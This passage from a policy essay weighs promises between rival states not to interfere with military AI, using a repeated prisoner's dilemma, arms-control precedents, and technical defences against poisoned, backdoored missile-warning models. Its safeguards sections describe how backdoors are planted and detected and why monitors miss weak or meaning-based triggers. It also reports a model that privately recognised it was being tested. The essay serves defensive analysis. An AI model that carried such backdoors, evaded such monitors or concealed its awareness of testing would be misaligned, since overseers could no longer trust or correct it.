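Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI (*Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, The Conversation, 2026). In this puzzle from game theory, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each does better still by betraying the other. Invented payoffs show how it applies to a promise of restraint. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

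| | B holds back | B interferes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A interferes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the countries meet only once, both will interfere. If B holds back, A gets 5 by interfering and 3 by holding back. If B interferes, A gets 1 by interfering and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so they end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

However, rivals usually meet again, so a country that cheats can lose the other's restraint later. Suppose the game repeats, and both countries hold back until one catches the other cheating, after which they interfere with each other permanently. Whether cheating is worthwhile then depends on two further numbers.

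The first number, *d*, is the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today. The weight is lower when leaders are impatient or doubt that the arrangement will last. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance that war will end the arrangement before the next round cannot have a *d* above 0.6. The second number, *q*, is the chance that the rival detects cheating in the round it happens.

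Cheating once gains 5 − 3 = 2 now. If the rival notices, the cheat loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. At today's value those losses add up to 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ and so on, which comes to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The cheat suffers them with probability *q*, so restraint pays when

*q* ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − *d*) / (*d*(3 − 1))

With *d* at 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The required chance rises to 67 per cent when *d* is 0.6 and 100 per cent when it is 0.5. Below 0.5, even certain detection will not prevent cheating. The promise is therefore weakest when war seems near, because leaders who expect no next round have nothing to lose by cheating.

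These results depend on the payoffs. Mutual interference with nuclear warning could lead to a nuclear war, so it might be worth −7 to each country instead of 1. Each country would then fear losing the other's restraint far more, and much poorer detection would be enough to deter cheating. But an attack on NC3 might also bring a greater reward if it seemed likely to stop the rival from retaliating, so the last column of the next table raises the payoff for cheating from 5 to 15.

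| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Detection needed, original payoffs | Detection needed if mutual interference is worth −7 | Detection needed if cheating is also worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 2% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% | Impossible |

A narrow nuclear promise is therefore easier to keep than a broad one, provided that leaders do not believe an attack on NC3 could win the war. Jiang worries about this belief, citing experts who think AI favours the attacker so strongly that a fast enough strike could paralyse a rival's ability to retaliate. He wants the two countries to discuss whether they accept that reasoning. In the war game, most teams with a cyber weapon used it against nuclear command, which suggests that the temptation to attack is real. Nuclear forces that can clearly survive a first strike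 reduce that temptation.

Xiao Qian, another contributor to the exchange with Sisson, thinks rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path for the United States and China. Judging by the game, a promise can work with less trust, because each country holds back for its own benefit. But they still need some trust when the evidence of cheating is ambiguous.

### When the accusation is false

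The model so far leaves out mistaken accusations. Suppose each round carries a 5 per cent chance that one country wrongly accuses the other of cheating. If any accusation ends restraint for good, the deal will last 1/0.05 = 20 rounds on average, even though neither country ever cheats. There is about an even chance that it will end within 14 rounds.

Expecting false accusations also weakens the motive for honesty, because countries have less reason to protect a deal that will probably break down anyway. With the original payoffs and *d* at 0.9, the prospect of false accusations removes nearly a third of the deal's benefit. The chance that a round of cheating ends the deal must then be at least 21 per cent, instead of 11, to make restraint worthwhile.

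A more forgiving rule would suspend restraint for, say, five rounds after an accusation and then restore it. With the same 5 per cent error rate, the two countries would spend about four-fifths of their rounds in restraint, for as long as the game lasted. But a temporary penalty makes cheating more attractive. Even with no false accusations, the chance of detection would have to rise from 11 to 27 per cent to deter it.

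A quick explanation might prevent some suspensions. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline through which one government could tell the other that a strange AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, has questioned whether the existing crisis line is useful, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says the Chinese system may need days to agree on a response. That is much too slow for a government with minutes to decide whether it is under attack, but it may still be fast enough to save the promise afterwards.

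### Unequal stakes and hidden breaches

The game gives both states equal payoffs for simplicity, but real payoffs are unlikely to be equal. If B depends little on AI, mutual interference may be worth 2.5 to it instead of 1. B then loses only half a point per round when the deal ends, and with *d* at 0.9 the detection chance needed to deter it rises to 44 per cent. If mutual interference is worth 3 or more to B, even certain detection will not deter it. As discussed earlier, a state that depends less on AI is a bigger obstacle to a broad promise than to a nuclear one.

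The model also assumes that both countries know immediately when a breach is detected. But a victim may keep quiet to protect the spy who told it or to feed the intruder false information. The cheat then goes unpunished for a while and doesn't know it has been caught. A victim that does complain may be unable to show its evidence, or may be wrong about who did it.

Backdoors fit the model worst. In the game, a cheater gains in the same round it cheats, whereas a government plants a backdoor in peacetime and uses it in war. By then the promise is already collapsing, so losing it is no punishment. Only the risk of discovery in peacetime can deter a government from planting one. If the owner had an 11 per cent chance of finding the backdoor each year, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of finding it within five years. That might be enough to worry a cautious government, but the experiments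 with poisoned models suggest that the yearly chance could be far lower than 11 per cent unless the owner checks more than the system's ordinary performance.

### Other countries

A promise between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. A terrorist group, or a state that wanted the two to quarrel, could interfere with one country's military AI and make it look like the other's work. If this raised the chance of a false accusation from 5 to 10 per cent per round, the average life of the unforgiving deal, which ends at the first accusation, would fall from 20 rounds to 10. Jiang includes third-party interference among the risks that the two countries should study together.

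Adding states to the promise would leave fewer outside it but create more chances for a dispute. Three states form three pairs. If each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false accusation in each round, and one accusation ended the arrangement for everyone, it would last about seven rounds on average. Separate promises between pairs would survive better, since a dispute between the United States and Russia would not have to end their promises with China.

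Two states that promised not to attack each other's military AI would still have to worry about weapons built for use against other countries. An American cyber weapon designed to attack Russia's missile-warning systems might work against China's with modest changes, and China could not tell from the weapon's existence which country it was meant for. So a promise that let the two states prepare weapons for use against others would leave some of their fear in place.

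Jiang suggests spreading precautions through existing relationships. China could talk to Pakistan, and the United States could talk to India and perhaps to North Korea and Israel. He thinks these states may run a greater risk of losing control of a crisis involving AI and nuclear weapons. He proposes dialogue, training and technical help. These are easier to extend than a promise of restraint because no country has to rely on all the others keeping their word.

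### The fear of helping an enemy

Mark Tsagas argues in The Conversation that governments are reluctant to limit military AI in large part because they fear a less conscientious enemy will exploit the limits. The same fear applies to a promise not to interfere with each other's military AI. In the game, a country that keeps the promise while its rival cheats gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had with no promise.

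The model can show how confident a government needs to be in its rival's honesty before it signs. If *d* is 0.9 and the detection chance is 11 per cent, a promise with an honest rival is worth 20 more than mutual interference over the life of the deal. A rival that cheats from the start does so for nine rounds on average before anyone notices, and the victim loses about 5 at today's value. Signing is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one in five chance that the rival is honest. If the victim lost 10 instead of 1 in each round of cheating, that chance would have to be at least 71 per cent. Defences that limit the harm from cheating can thus make a government more willing to sign.

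American sceptics think China is the side likely to cheat. CNAS acknowledges their concern that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and agrees that China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal is a reason for vigilance. It replies that the United States already has a settled policy on military AI, so American diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting new limits on what their forces can do. This is a good argument for holding talks, but it leaves the objection to a restraint commitment unanswered, because such a commitment is by definition a new limit.

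A Townhall article takes a harder line, calling arms control that nobody can verify "theater" and proposing agreements based on observable behaviour and prohibited missions. Attacking missile-warning systems could be a prohibited mission, but a successful covert attack leaves little behaviour to observe. In the game, this demand for verification is stricter than necessary when leaders expect to deal with each other for a long time, because an 11 per cent chance of detection can then be enough to deter an attack. The demand becomes reasonable as war approaches, when even a high chance of being caught may not deter anyone.

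## Earlier promises not to interfere, and how they held

No government appears to have promised not to interfere with another's military AI, but since 1971 governments have made similar promises about missile-warning systems, spy satellites, warships, command networks, power grids and trade secrets. Some of these promises lasted for decades, while others made little visible difference.

### Missile warning

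The closest precedent is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each government must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side also promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

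The agreement requires the victim of interference to tell the state it suspects, but does not forbid the interference itself. Telling the suspect gives an innocent state the chance to deny responsibility before anyone acts on the suspicion. The clause refers to warning systems without mentioning any technology, so it covers systems that use machine learning just as it covered those that ran on the computers of 1971.

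In 1975 the infrared sensors of an American warning satellite blacked out, and some American experts suspected a Soviet laser. The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* attributes the blackout to an unusually large fire on a Soviet gas pipeline. Had this happened during a crisis, a quick exchange of messages might have been the only way to clear up the mistake.

The weakness of the 1971 agreement is that only the affected state knows whether it has seen anything worth reporting. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter several days later, which suggests that nobody had used the agreement's procedure to reassure him.

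The agreement was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. In a related practice, Russia went on sharing information about its missile launches even after it invaded Ukraine, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*. But announcing a launch carries little risk and stops others from mistaking a test for an attack. Admitting that a warning system may be failing is harder, because it reveals a weakness to the state most likely to exploit it.

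### Satellites

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences and long-range missiles. The agreements did not provide for inspectors on the ground, so each side had to count the other's weapons itself, mostly from orbit. Each therefore promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls a polite way of saying spy satellites. One of the agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, was the first treaty to contain such a promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

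The polite wording let the two governments protect spy satellites that neither would discuss in public. *Arms control and satellites*, a history in The Space Review based on declassified documents, recounts that the office in charge of America's spy satellites did not want the government to admit having any. A promise about military AI could use similarly indirect wording, since a state could accept a rule about missile-warning equipment without revealing which parts of it use AI.

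The wording was also vague. The treaty does not define interference, and it left open whether developing anti-satellite weapons counted.

A satellite's owner can tell that it has stopped working, but often can't tell why. During the negotiations, the French press reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite. The American satellite office had no sign of this. The reports seem to have come from Soviet anti-satellite tests and a rocket fault that put an American warning satellite into the wrong orbit. In 1977 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) installed a telescope on an Iranian mountaintop to detect lasers aimed at satellites from a Soviet test range. According to another article in The Space Review, the Iranian revolution forced the CIA to abandon the site before the telescope was working.

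Both countries faced accusations of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* cited reports that Moscow was jamming American satellites during Soviet missile tests, and argued that the United States should therefore finish testing its own anti-satellite weapon. The United States shone lasers at Soviet satellites from Hawaii and New Mexico. In the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites*, Air Force officials said they were only measuring distances, but other intelligence sources believed the lasers had disrupted infrared sensors, in breach of the 1972 promise. There is no public evidence that either country ever destroyed one of the other's satellites.

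The 1972 agreements also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise ambiguous cases in private. It worked less well when governments preferred to argue in public. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, while accusations in the press made useful discussion there harder.

Later treaties repeated the promise, most recently New START. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) argues that the promise also reassured both governments about their warning systems. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, analysts have had more reason to suspect an attack if a warning satellite goes blind. Moscow said neither country had any remaining obligations under the treaty, according to AFP's *China shuns calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses* (2026). Six months later, the Russian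 newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there were no talks on a replacement.

Part of the promise not to interfere with satellites may survive. Krepon pointed out that a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests contains the same promise and renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice. Neither side appears to have done so, but the clause protects only the means of checking on those tests. The satellite promise repeatedly ended along with the weapons limits it served, while the 1971 agreement, which stood alone, outlasted most of those limits. This is a reason to put a promise about military AI in its own agreement.

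### Warships

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft made threatening passes. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 forbids crews to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, according to a summary by FAS. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance. Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two navies meet every year to review them.

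A breach is usually obvious because the crews on both ships can see and photograph it. Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012), but they never stopped entirely. Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in 2016.

*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials considered postponing the annual IncSea meeting in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier. The United States had also complained of six breaches in eight days against the landing ship USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise, and two more incidents followed. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that if the meeting was postponed, the Soviets might claim that the agreement had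 broken down. The adviser also argued that the meeting was the proper place to complain about breaches. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish hospitality outside the capital.

The discussions seem to have worked. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The two navies kept cooperating through a series of accusations. Under a less forgiving rule in the repeated game described earlier, the arrangement would have ended in 1980.

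The navies were still holding these consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports that communication through a separate channel between senior commanders stopped that autumn, and that the two countries did not agree to restore it until February 2026.

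### Command networks

In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent their forces from interfering with each other's command and control networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control a country's forces. Personnel who detect interference may inform the other side's forces, which must quickly stop if they find that they are the cause. An annex gives the radio frequencies to use, and a joint military commission was to meet at least once a year.

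The rule applies only in peacetime and only when the two sides' forces are close to each other. Soviet and American officials said it covered only unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. It would apply, for example, if one ship's transmitter accidentally drowned out another's radios.

It would do much less for military AI. It covers only those operating close to the other side's forces, and a hacker can enter a system from another country. A poisoned model also may not "hamper, interrupt or limit" anything, because the network can deliver every message on time while the model's advice is wrong. A new promise would have to forbid corrupting or falsifying information as well as blocking it.

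The procedure is still worth copying because the accused side can stop without admitting that it acted on purpose, which helps both governments end a dispute when a breach may have been an accident. Russia Matters has suggested the agreement as a model for preventing dangerous cyber incidents.

It is hard to say how well the agreement held. It took effect in January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It was still in force in 2020, but no well-known dispute has tested its clause on command networks.

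### Cyberspace

Two promises from 2015 deal more directly with the methods an attacker would use against AI. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations (UN) on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not breach international law by intentionally damaging infrastructure that serves the public. They should also try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology, a phrase that reasonably describes backdoors.

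The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by these norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack almost five years later. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers had established themselves in American energy, water and communications networks so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. Both Russia and China denied responsibility.

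The norms may have discouraged some attacks, but there is little sign of it. Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, and victims have had no regular place to take a complaint. In 2025 governments agreed to create a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, but it is for discussion and will not judge who broke a norm.

The other promise came in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also arranged regular ministerial talks and a hotline. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply by 2016, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By then the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and it later threatened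 sanctions. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

This promise was narrow, but it depended on motive. Stealing an aircraft design broke it if the spy took the file for a manufacturer but not if he took it for the air force, and the victim would see the same theft either way. A promise about military AI would have the same weakness if it depended on whether the attacker meant to target the AI.

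### Anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. More than 30 other countries later made the same promise. The UN General Assembly supported it by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

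A breach would be hard to hide, because several countries track debris in orbit. None of the countries that made the promise appears to have broken it, but it was easy for most of them to keep. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and of these only the United States appears to have joined. The participants remain free to build the missiles and to jam or dazzle satellites. This is some evidence that if one country announced restraint towards military AI and waited for others to follow, its friends might join quickly and its rivals might not.

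### What the lasting promises had in common

| Promise | Can the victim see a breach and its cause? | Do both sides depend on the protected thing? | Is the scope narrow? | Is there a regular forum? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning notices, 1971 | Only the side that should report knows | Yes | Yes | Hotline and consultations | Long-lived, with little public evidence of use |
| Satellites, 1972 | The effect, but often not the cause | Yes | Yes, though vague | Yes | Disputed jamming and lasers, no known destruction |
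| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far fewer incidents, some breaches |
| Command networks, 1989 | Sometimes | Yes | Very | Yes | Barely tested |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Seldom quickly | Unequally | No | Not at first | Several apparent breaches |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Seldom quickly | Unequally | Yes, but it depends on motive | Yes | A decline, then accusations of breach |
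| Anti-satellite tests, since 2022 | Yes | Unequally | Yes | No | Kept by those who joined, but rivals stayed out |

Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since the four older promises were all between the same two countries. The comparison suggests that a regular forum is not enough, because the promise on commercial theft had one. Perfect visibility does not seem essential, since the satellite promise mostly held even though neither side could always tell an attack from an accident. Equal dependence looks more important. Both superpowers needed satellites to count missiles, and both had sailors who could drown in a collision, but American companies probably had more secrets worth stealing in 2015 than Chinese companies did.

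Rival states are much more likely to depend equally on military AI for nuclear warning and command than for ordinary targeting. They can easily detect missile strikes and jamming but would struggle to detect data poisoning and backdoors, so in this respect a promise about AI would resemble the cyber promises more than the naval one.

Negotiators can choose a narrow scope, but it also has to be one that soldiers can follow. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found that early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing broke down in war partly because they were hard to obey in practice. A ban that covered jamming at the front would probably fail in the same way.

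The United States and China have the beginnings of a forum in the AI dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September 2026. The naval meetings were useful because officers who understood ships brought specific cases and kept attending when relations were bad. The new dialogue has not yet been through a period of relations as bad as 1980.

### Did the promises forbid only what nobody wanted to do?

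A sceptic could argue that the successful promises held simply because states had little wish to break them. Scharre and Lamberth lend this some support, judging military value to be the most important influence on whether states want arms control and saying that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. The promise not to test anti-satellite missiles fits this explanation well, because most of the countries that made it had no such missiles.

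The explanation fits the naval agreement poorly. The two fleets were having about 100 incidents a year, so someone evidently thought harassment was useful. After complaints, each side gave up practices it had used regularly.

It does not fully explain the satellite promise either. An American study described in The Space Review found that the Soviet Union had an interceptor able to reach satellites 2,500 nautical miles up, and intended to use electronic warfare against satellites in wartime. Moscow clearly saw military value in attacking satellites and had the means to do it, yet it apparently destroyed none of America's.

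The sceptic's case is stronger for wartime. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so nobody knows whether either would have spared the other's satellites in a war. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) notes that earlier attempts to restrain new weapons often collapsed under the pressures of war, even when both sides had wanted restraint.

A promise not to interfere with military AI would require more restraint than the 1972 promise on satellites. The 1972 promise allowed both countries to prepare to attack satellites as long as they did not attack them, and the Soviet Union prepared openly enough for American analysts to describe its weapons. Preparing to corrupt a rival's AI can mean planting a backdoor in it during peacetime, which a promise not to interfere would forbid. The nearest precedent for such hidden preparation is malware placed in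 civilian networks, which the UN norms do not seem to have stopped.

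## Technical safeguards that limit the damage

A promise not to plant backdoors does little for a government that may already have one in its systems. Technical safeguards can help by making an AI system harder to corrupt, revealing corruption or limiting the harm when the system fails. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single safeguard is enough. The report summarises a programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, launched in 2019.

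An invented example shows what each safeguard can do. Country A uses satellites to look for the heat of missile launches, and a model labels each hot spot "launch" or "no launch". Country A trained the model on two million images, some of them from a commercial archive. Three years ago, country B bribed an employee of the archive to add 400 pictures of launches beside three small fires in a row, labeled "no launch". In this example the attack worked, so the model performs well in daily use but will label any missile that B launches beside three such fires "no launch".

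### Records of where data came from

A program can reduce any file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file, even by one pixel in an image. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A model's owner can sign its finished weights in the same way to make tampering detectable.

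Signatures do not help here, because the archive signed the pictures after the bribed employee had added the false labels. They would have exposed B if it had swapped pictures on their way from the archive to A. If A later begins to suspect the archive, A's engineers can use the records to find every image that came from there and train a new model without them.

Signing files causes almost no delay. The main drawback is that rejecting data without a reliable history could leave A with far fewer pictures. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public datasets and ready-made models that AI developers now depend on.

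### Training and testing against hostile inputs

Engineers can harden a model against evasion by attacking it during training. A program searches for the slight change to each picture that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. If the search takes ten steps per picture, training needs roughly ten times as much computation. The hardened model also tends to do somewhat worse on ordinary pictures, a trade-off that Hoffman and Kim describe.

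This would help A against an enemy who disguises a launch with small changes to its appearance. It would probably leave the backdoor in place, because the search is unlikely to try a change as large as adding three fires. Guessing triggers may not work either. In some experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoored language models usually behaved normally when given a similar but inexact trigger, so a tester who tried two fires might see nothing wrong.

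Ordinary accuracy tests are even less likely to reveal the problem, because they measure how often a system fails by chance, while an enemy deliberately chooses conditions that make it fail.

Testing is also a slow way to show that accidents are rare. Andrew Fishberg, in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of self-driving cars. Human drivers have about one chance in a million of dying per hour on the road. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, its maker would need about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years, and would have to start again after any change to the software.

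According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, current military certification procedures were developed for conventional systems and include few measures suited to AI. An army might train a system on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe, then find that it performs badly in the tropics. Wehsener and colleagues also found that policymakers' unfamiliarity with AI kept them from identifying ways to evaluate it.

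CSET recommends that armed forces repeatedly certify the units that use decision-support systems, and formally examine operators who take part in lethal operations. It also recommends that an officer in each unit record AI failures and report them to superiors. A might find its first clue in such a log, perhaps an entry showing that the system missed a test launch near a burning refinery.

### Searching a model for backdoors

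Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis compares the suspect model's weights with those of clean models. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to find an input pattern that reliably produces a suspicious output. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests, but it needs much more computation.

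The best recent results in detecting backdoors come from small models. A weight scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained with smaller adjustments than usual. A correction removed these false alarms, but for one family of models the researchers had only one clean example to set the threshold.

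Less reliable backdoors are harder to find. Four teams in the TrojAI programme scored perfectly on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An earlier test on question-answering models, however, found only a slight decline in detection. An attacker who needs a missile-warning model to fail only once might accept a less reliable backdoor to reduce the risk of discovery.

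Triggers based on meaning rather than a fixed phrase are also hard to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to extract triggers without prior knowledge of them, relying on poisoned models' tendency to repeat memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

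Inspectors who can only type questions and read answers have less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding each answer back to the model as the next question. This exposed a backdoor trigger in 2.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.8 per cent when the researchers repeated a prompt. On one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

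A's model is small, which helps weight analysis. But A needs clean models for comparison, and if it trains them on pictures from the same archive, they will have the same backdoor and the suspect model will look normal. The analysis might catch B's backdoor if A has enough data from other sources to train the clean models.

Finding the backdoor would not tell A who put it there, or whether anyone did. Clean models also learn false shortcuts, and Reese and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" as if they had been planted. A's model might have learned to ignore rows of fires because its training data included so many oil fields. A also could not just cut the backdoor out, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one completely without harming the model's normal performance. The safest remedy is to retrain the model on data that A trusts.

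### Monitoring a model's internal activity

Engineers can also monitor a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes each input. The simplest monitor is a linear probe. To build one, engineers record the activity for inputs with the trigger and for inputs without it, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores each new input by how far its activity lies in that direction.

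In the TrojAI programme, probes on 40 language models scored an average of 0.935. This is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen input that sets off the backdoor above a randomly chosen input that does not. Guessing would score 0.5. However, the researchers built the probes using triggers they already knew, whereas A does not know about the three fires.

Anomaly detectors can detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because they learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. How well they work depends heavily on the method. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two established detectors did little better than guessing on harder backdoors, while a new method was almost perfect. A detector like the new one might flag the three fires and warn A's officers not to rely on the model's "no launch" output.

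Even a good detector can overwhelm its users with false warnings. If A's satellites produce 10,000 images a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100, officers have 100 false warnings to check every day. Monitoring also takes computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, cite an Anthropic finding that checking a language model's output in real time can add over 20 per cent to running costs.

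Researchers once hoped that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, would fully explain a model's reasoning. By late 2026 two leading teams had given priority to more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was turning to practical problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

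One of the more promising tools translates a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state and another to reconstruct the state from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method showed that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

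Anthropic already uses such tools in its working monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Detecting a backdoor's activity is also easier than controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but changing those features did not always change the behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. A military could reasonably use these tools to decide what to investigate, but not to declare a model safe.

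### Measures of confidence

Commanders also need to know when a system encounters something unlike its training data. Fishberg gives the example of satellite navigation, where the receiver can estimate its own error from measurements such as signal strength, and the map shows the uncertainty as a pale blue circle. A learned model's probability is a less reliable guide, because training rewards correct labels and not the recognition of unfamiliar things. Engineers can add a separate check that compares each new input with the training data and refers the most unusual ones to a person.

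Having the system report unfamiliar inputs would help if B introduced a rocket with exhaust unlike any in the training data. It would fail against the poisoned data, because the model was trained on 400 pictures of launches beside three fires and learned the wrong answer from them. The system would probably report such a launch as familiar.

Referring unfamiliar images to officers adds work and delay. If A referred the least familiar 2 per cent of its 10,000 daily images, the officers would have 200 to examine, nearly all of them harmless.

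### Independent sensors and a simple fallback

A second sensor can reveal an error even if nobody knows what caused it. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' readings. The next table assumes that each sensor misses 1 launch in 100, gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, and fails independently of the others.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Launches missed | False alarms when there is no launch |
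|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors agree | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million |

The two-of-three rule improves both figures. This matters because nuclear command must satisfy what the Federation of American Scientists calls the "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. A safeguard that prevents false alarms by suppressing real ones would meet only half of the rule.

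The calculation is wrong if the sensors share a fault. Suppose A combines its satellite model with a radar and a second satellite model trained on the same archive as the first. When B launches beside three fires, both satellite models report "no launch" and outvote the radar, so the system discards the radar's correct warning.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to detect backdoors in language models. Some developers speed up a large model by having a small one draft the text, which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a trigger in the input activates a backdoor in the large model, it rejects much more of the draft. In the main experiments, checking the rejection rate missed at most 0.3 per cent of inputs with a trigger, and it added almost no computation because the small model was already running. The check works much less well if the small model has learned the same backdoor.

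A simple rule without machine learning offers more independence. For example, A could raise an alarm whenever a hot spot stays above a fixed brightness for 20 seconds and moves as a rocket would. Fishberg notes that launch-detection systems have used tuned thresholds of this general kind for decades. The rule has no training data to poison, and it would catch B's missile whether or not there were fires, provided that the sensor was sound.

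The rule would also give more false alarms than a good model. A has to run it all the time alongside the model, because nothing in the model's output would prompt anyone to switch it on. Officers must also practise working from the rule and the radar, or the fallback will be unusable in practice. In the invented case, this layer is the most likely to save A, with the radar confirming the launch some minutes later.

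### Proof for small components

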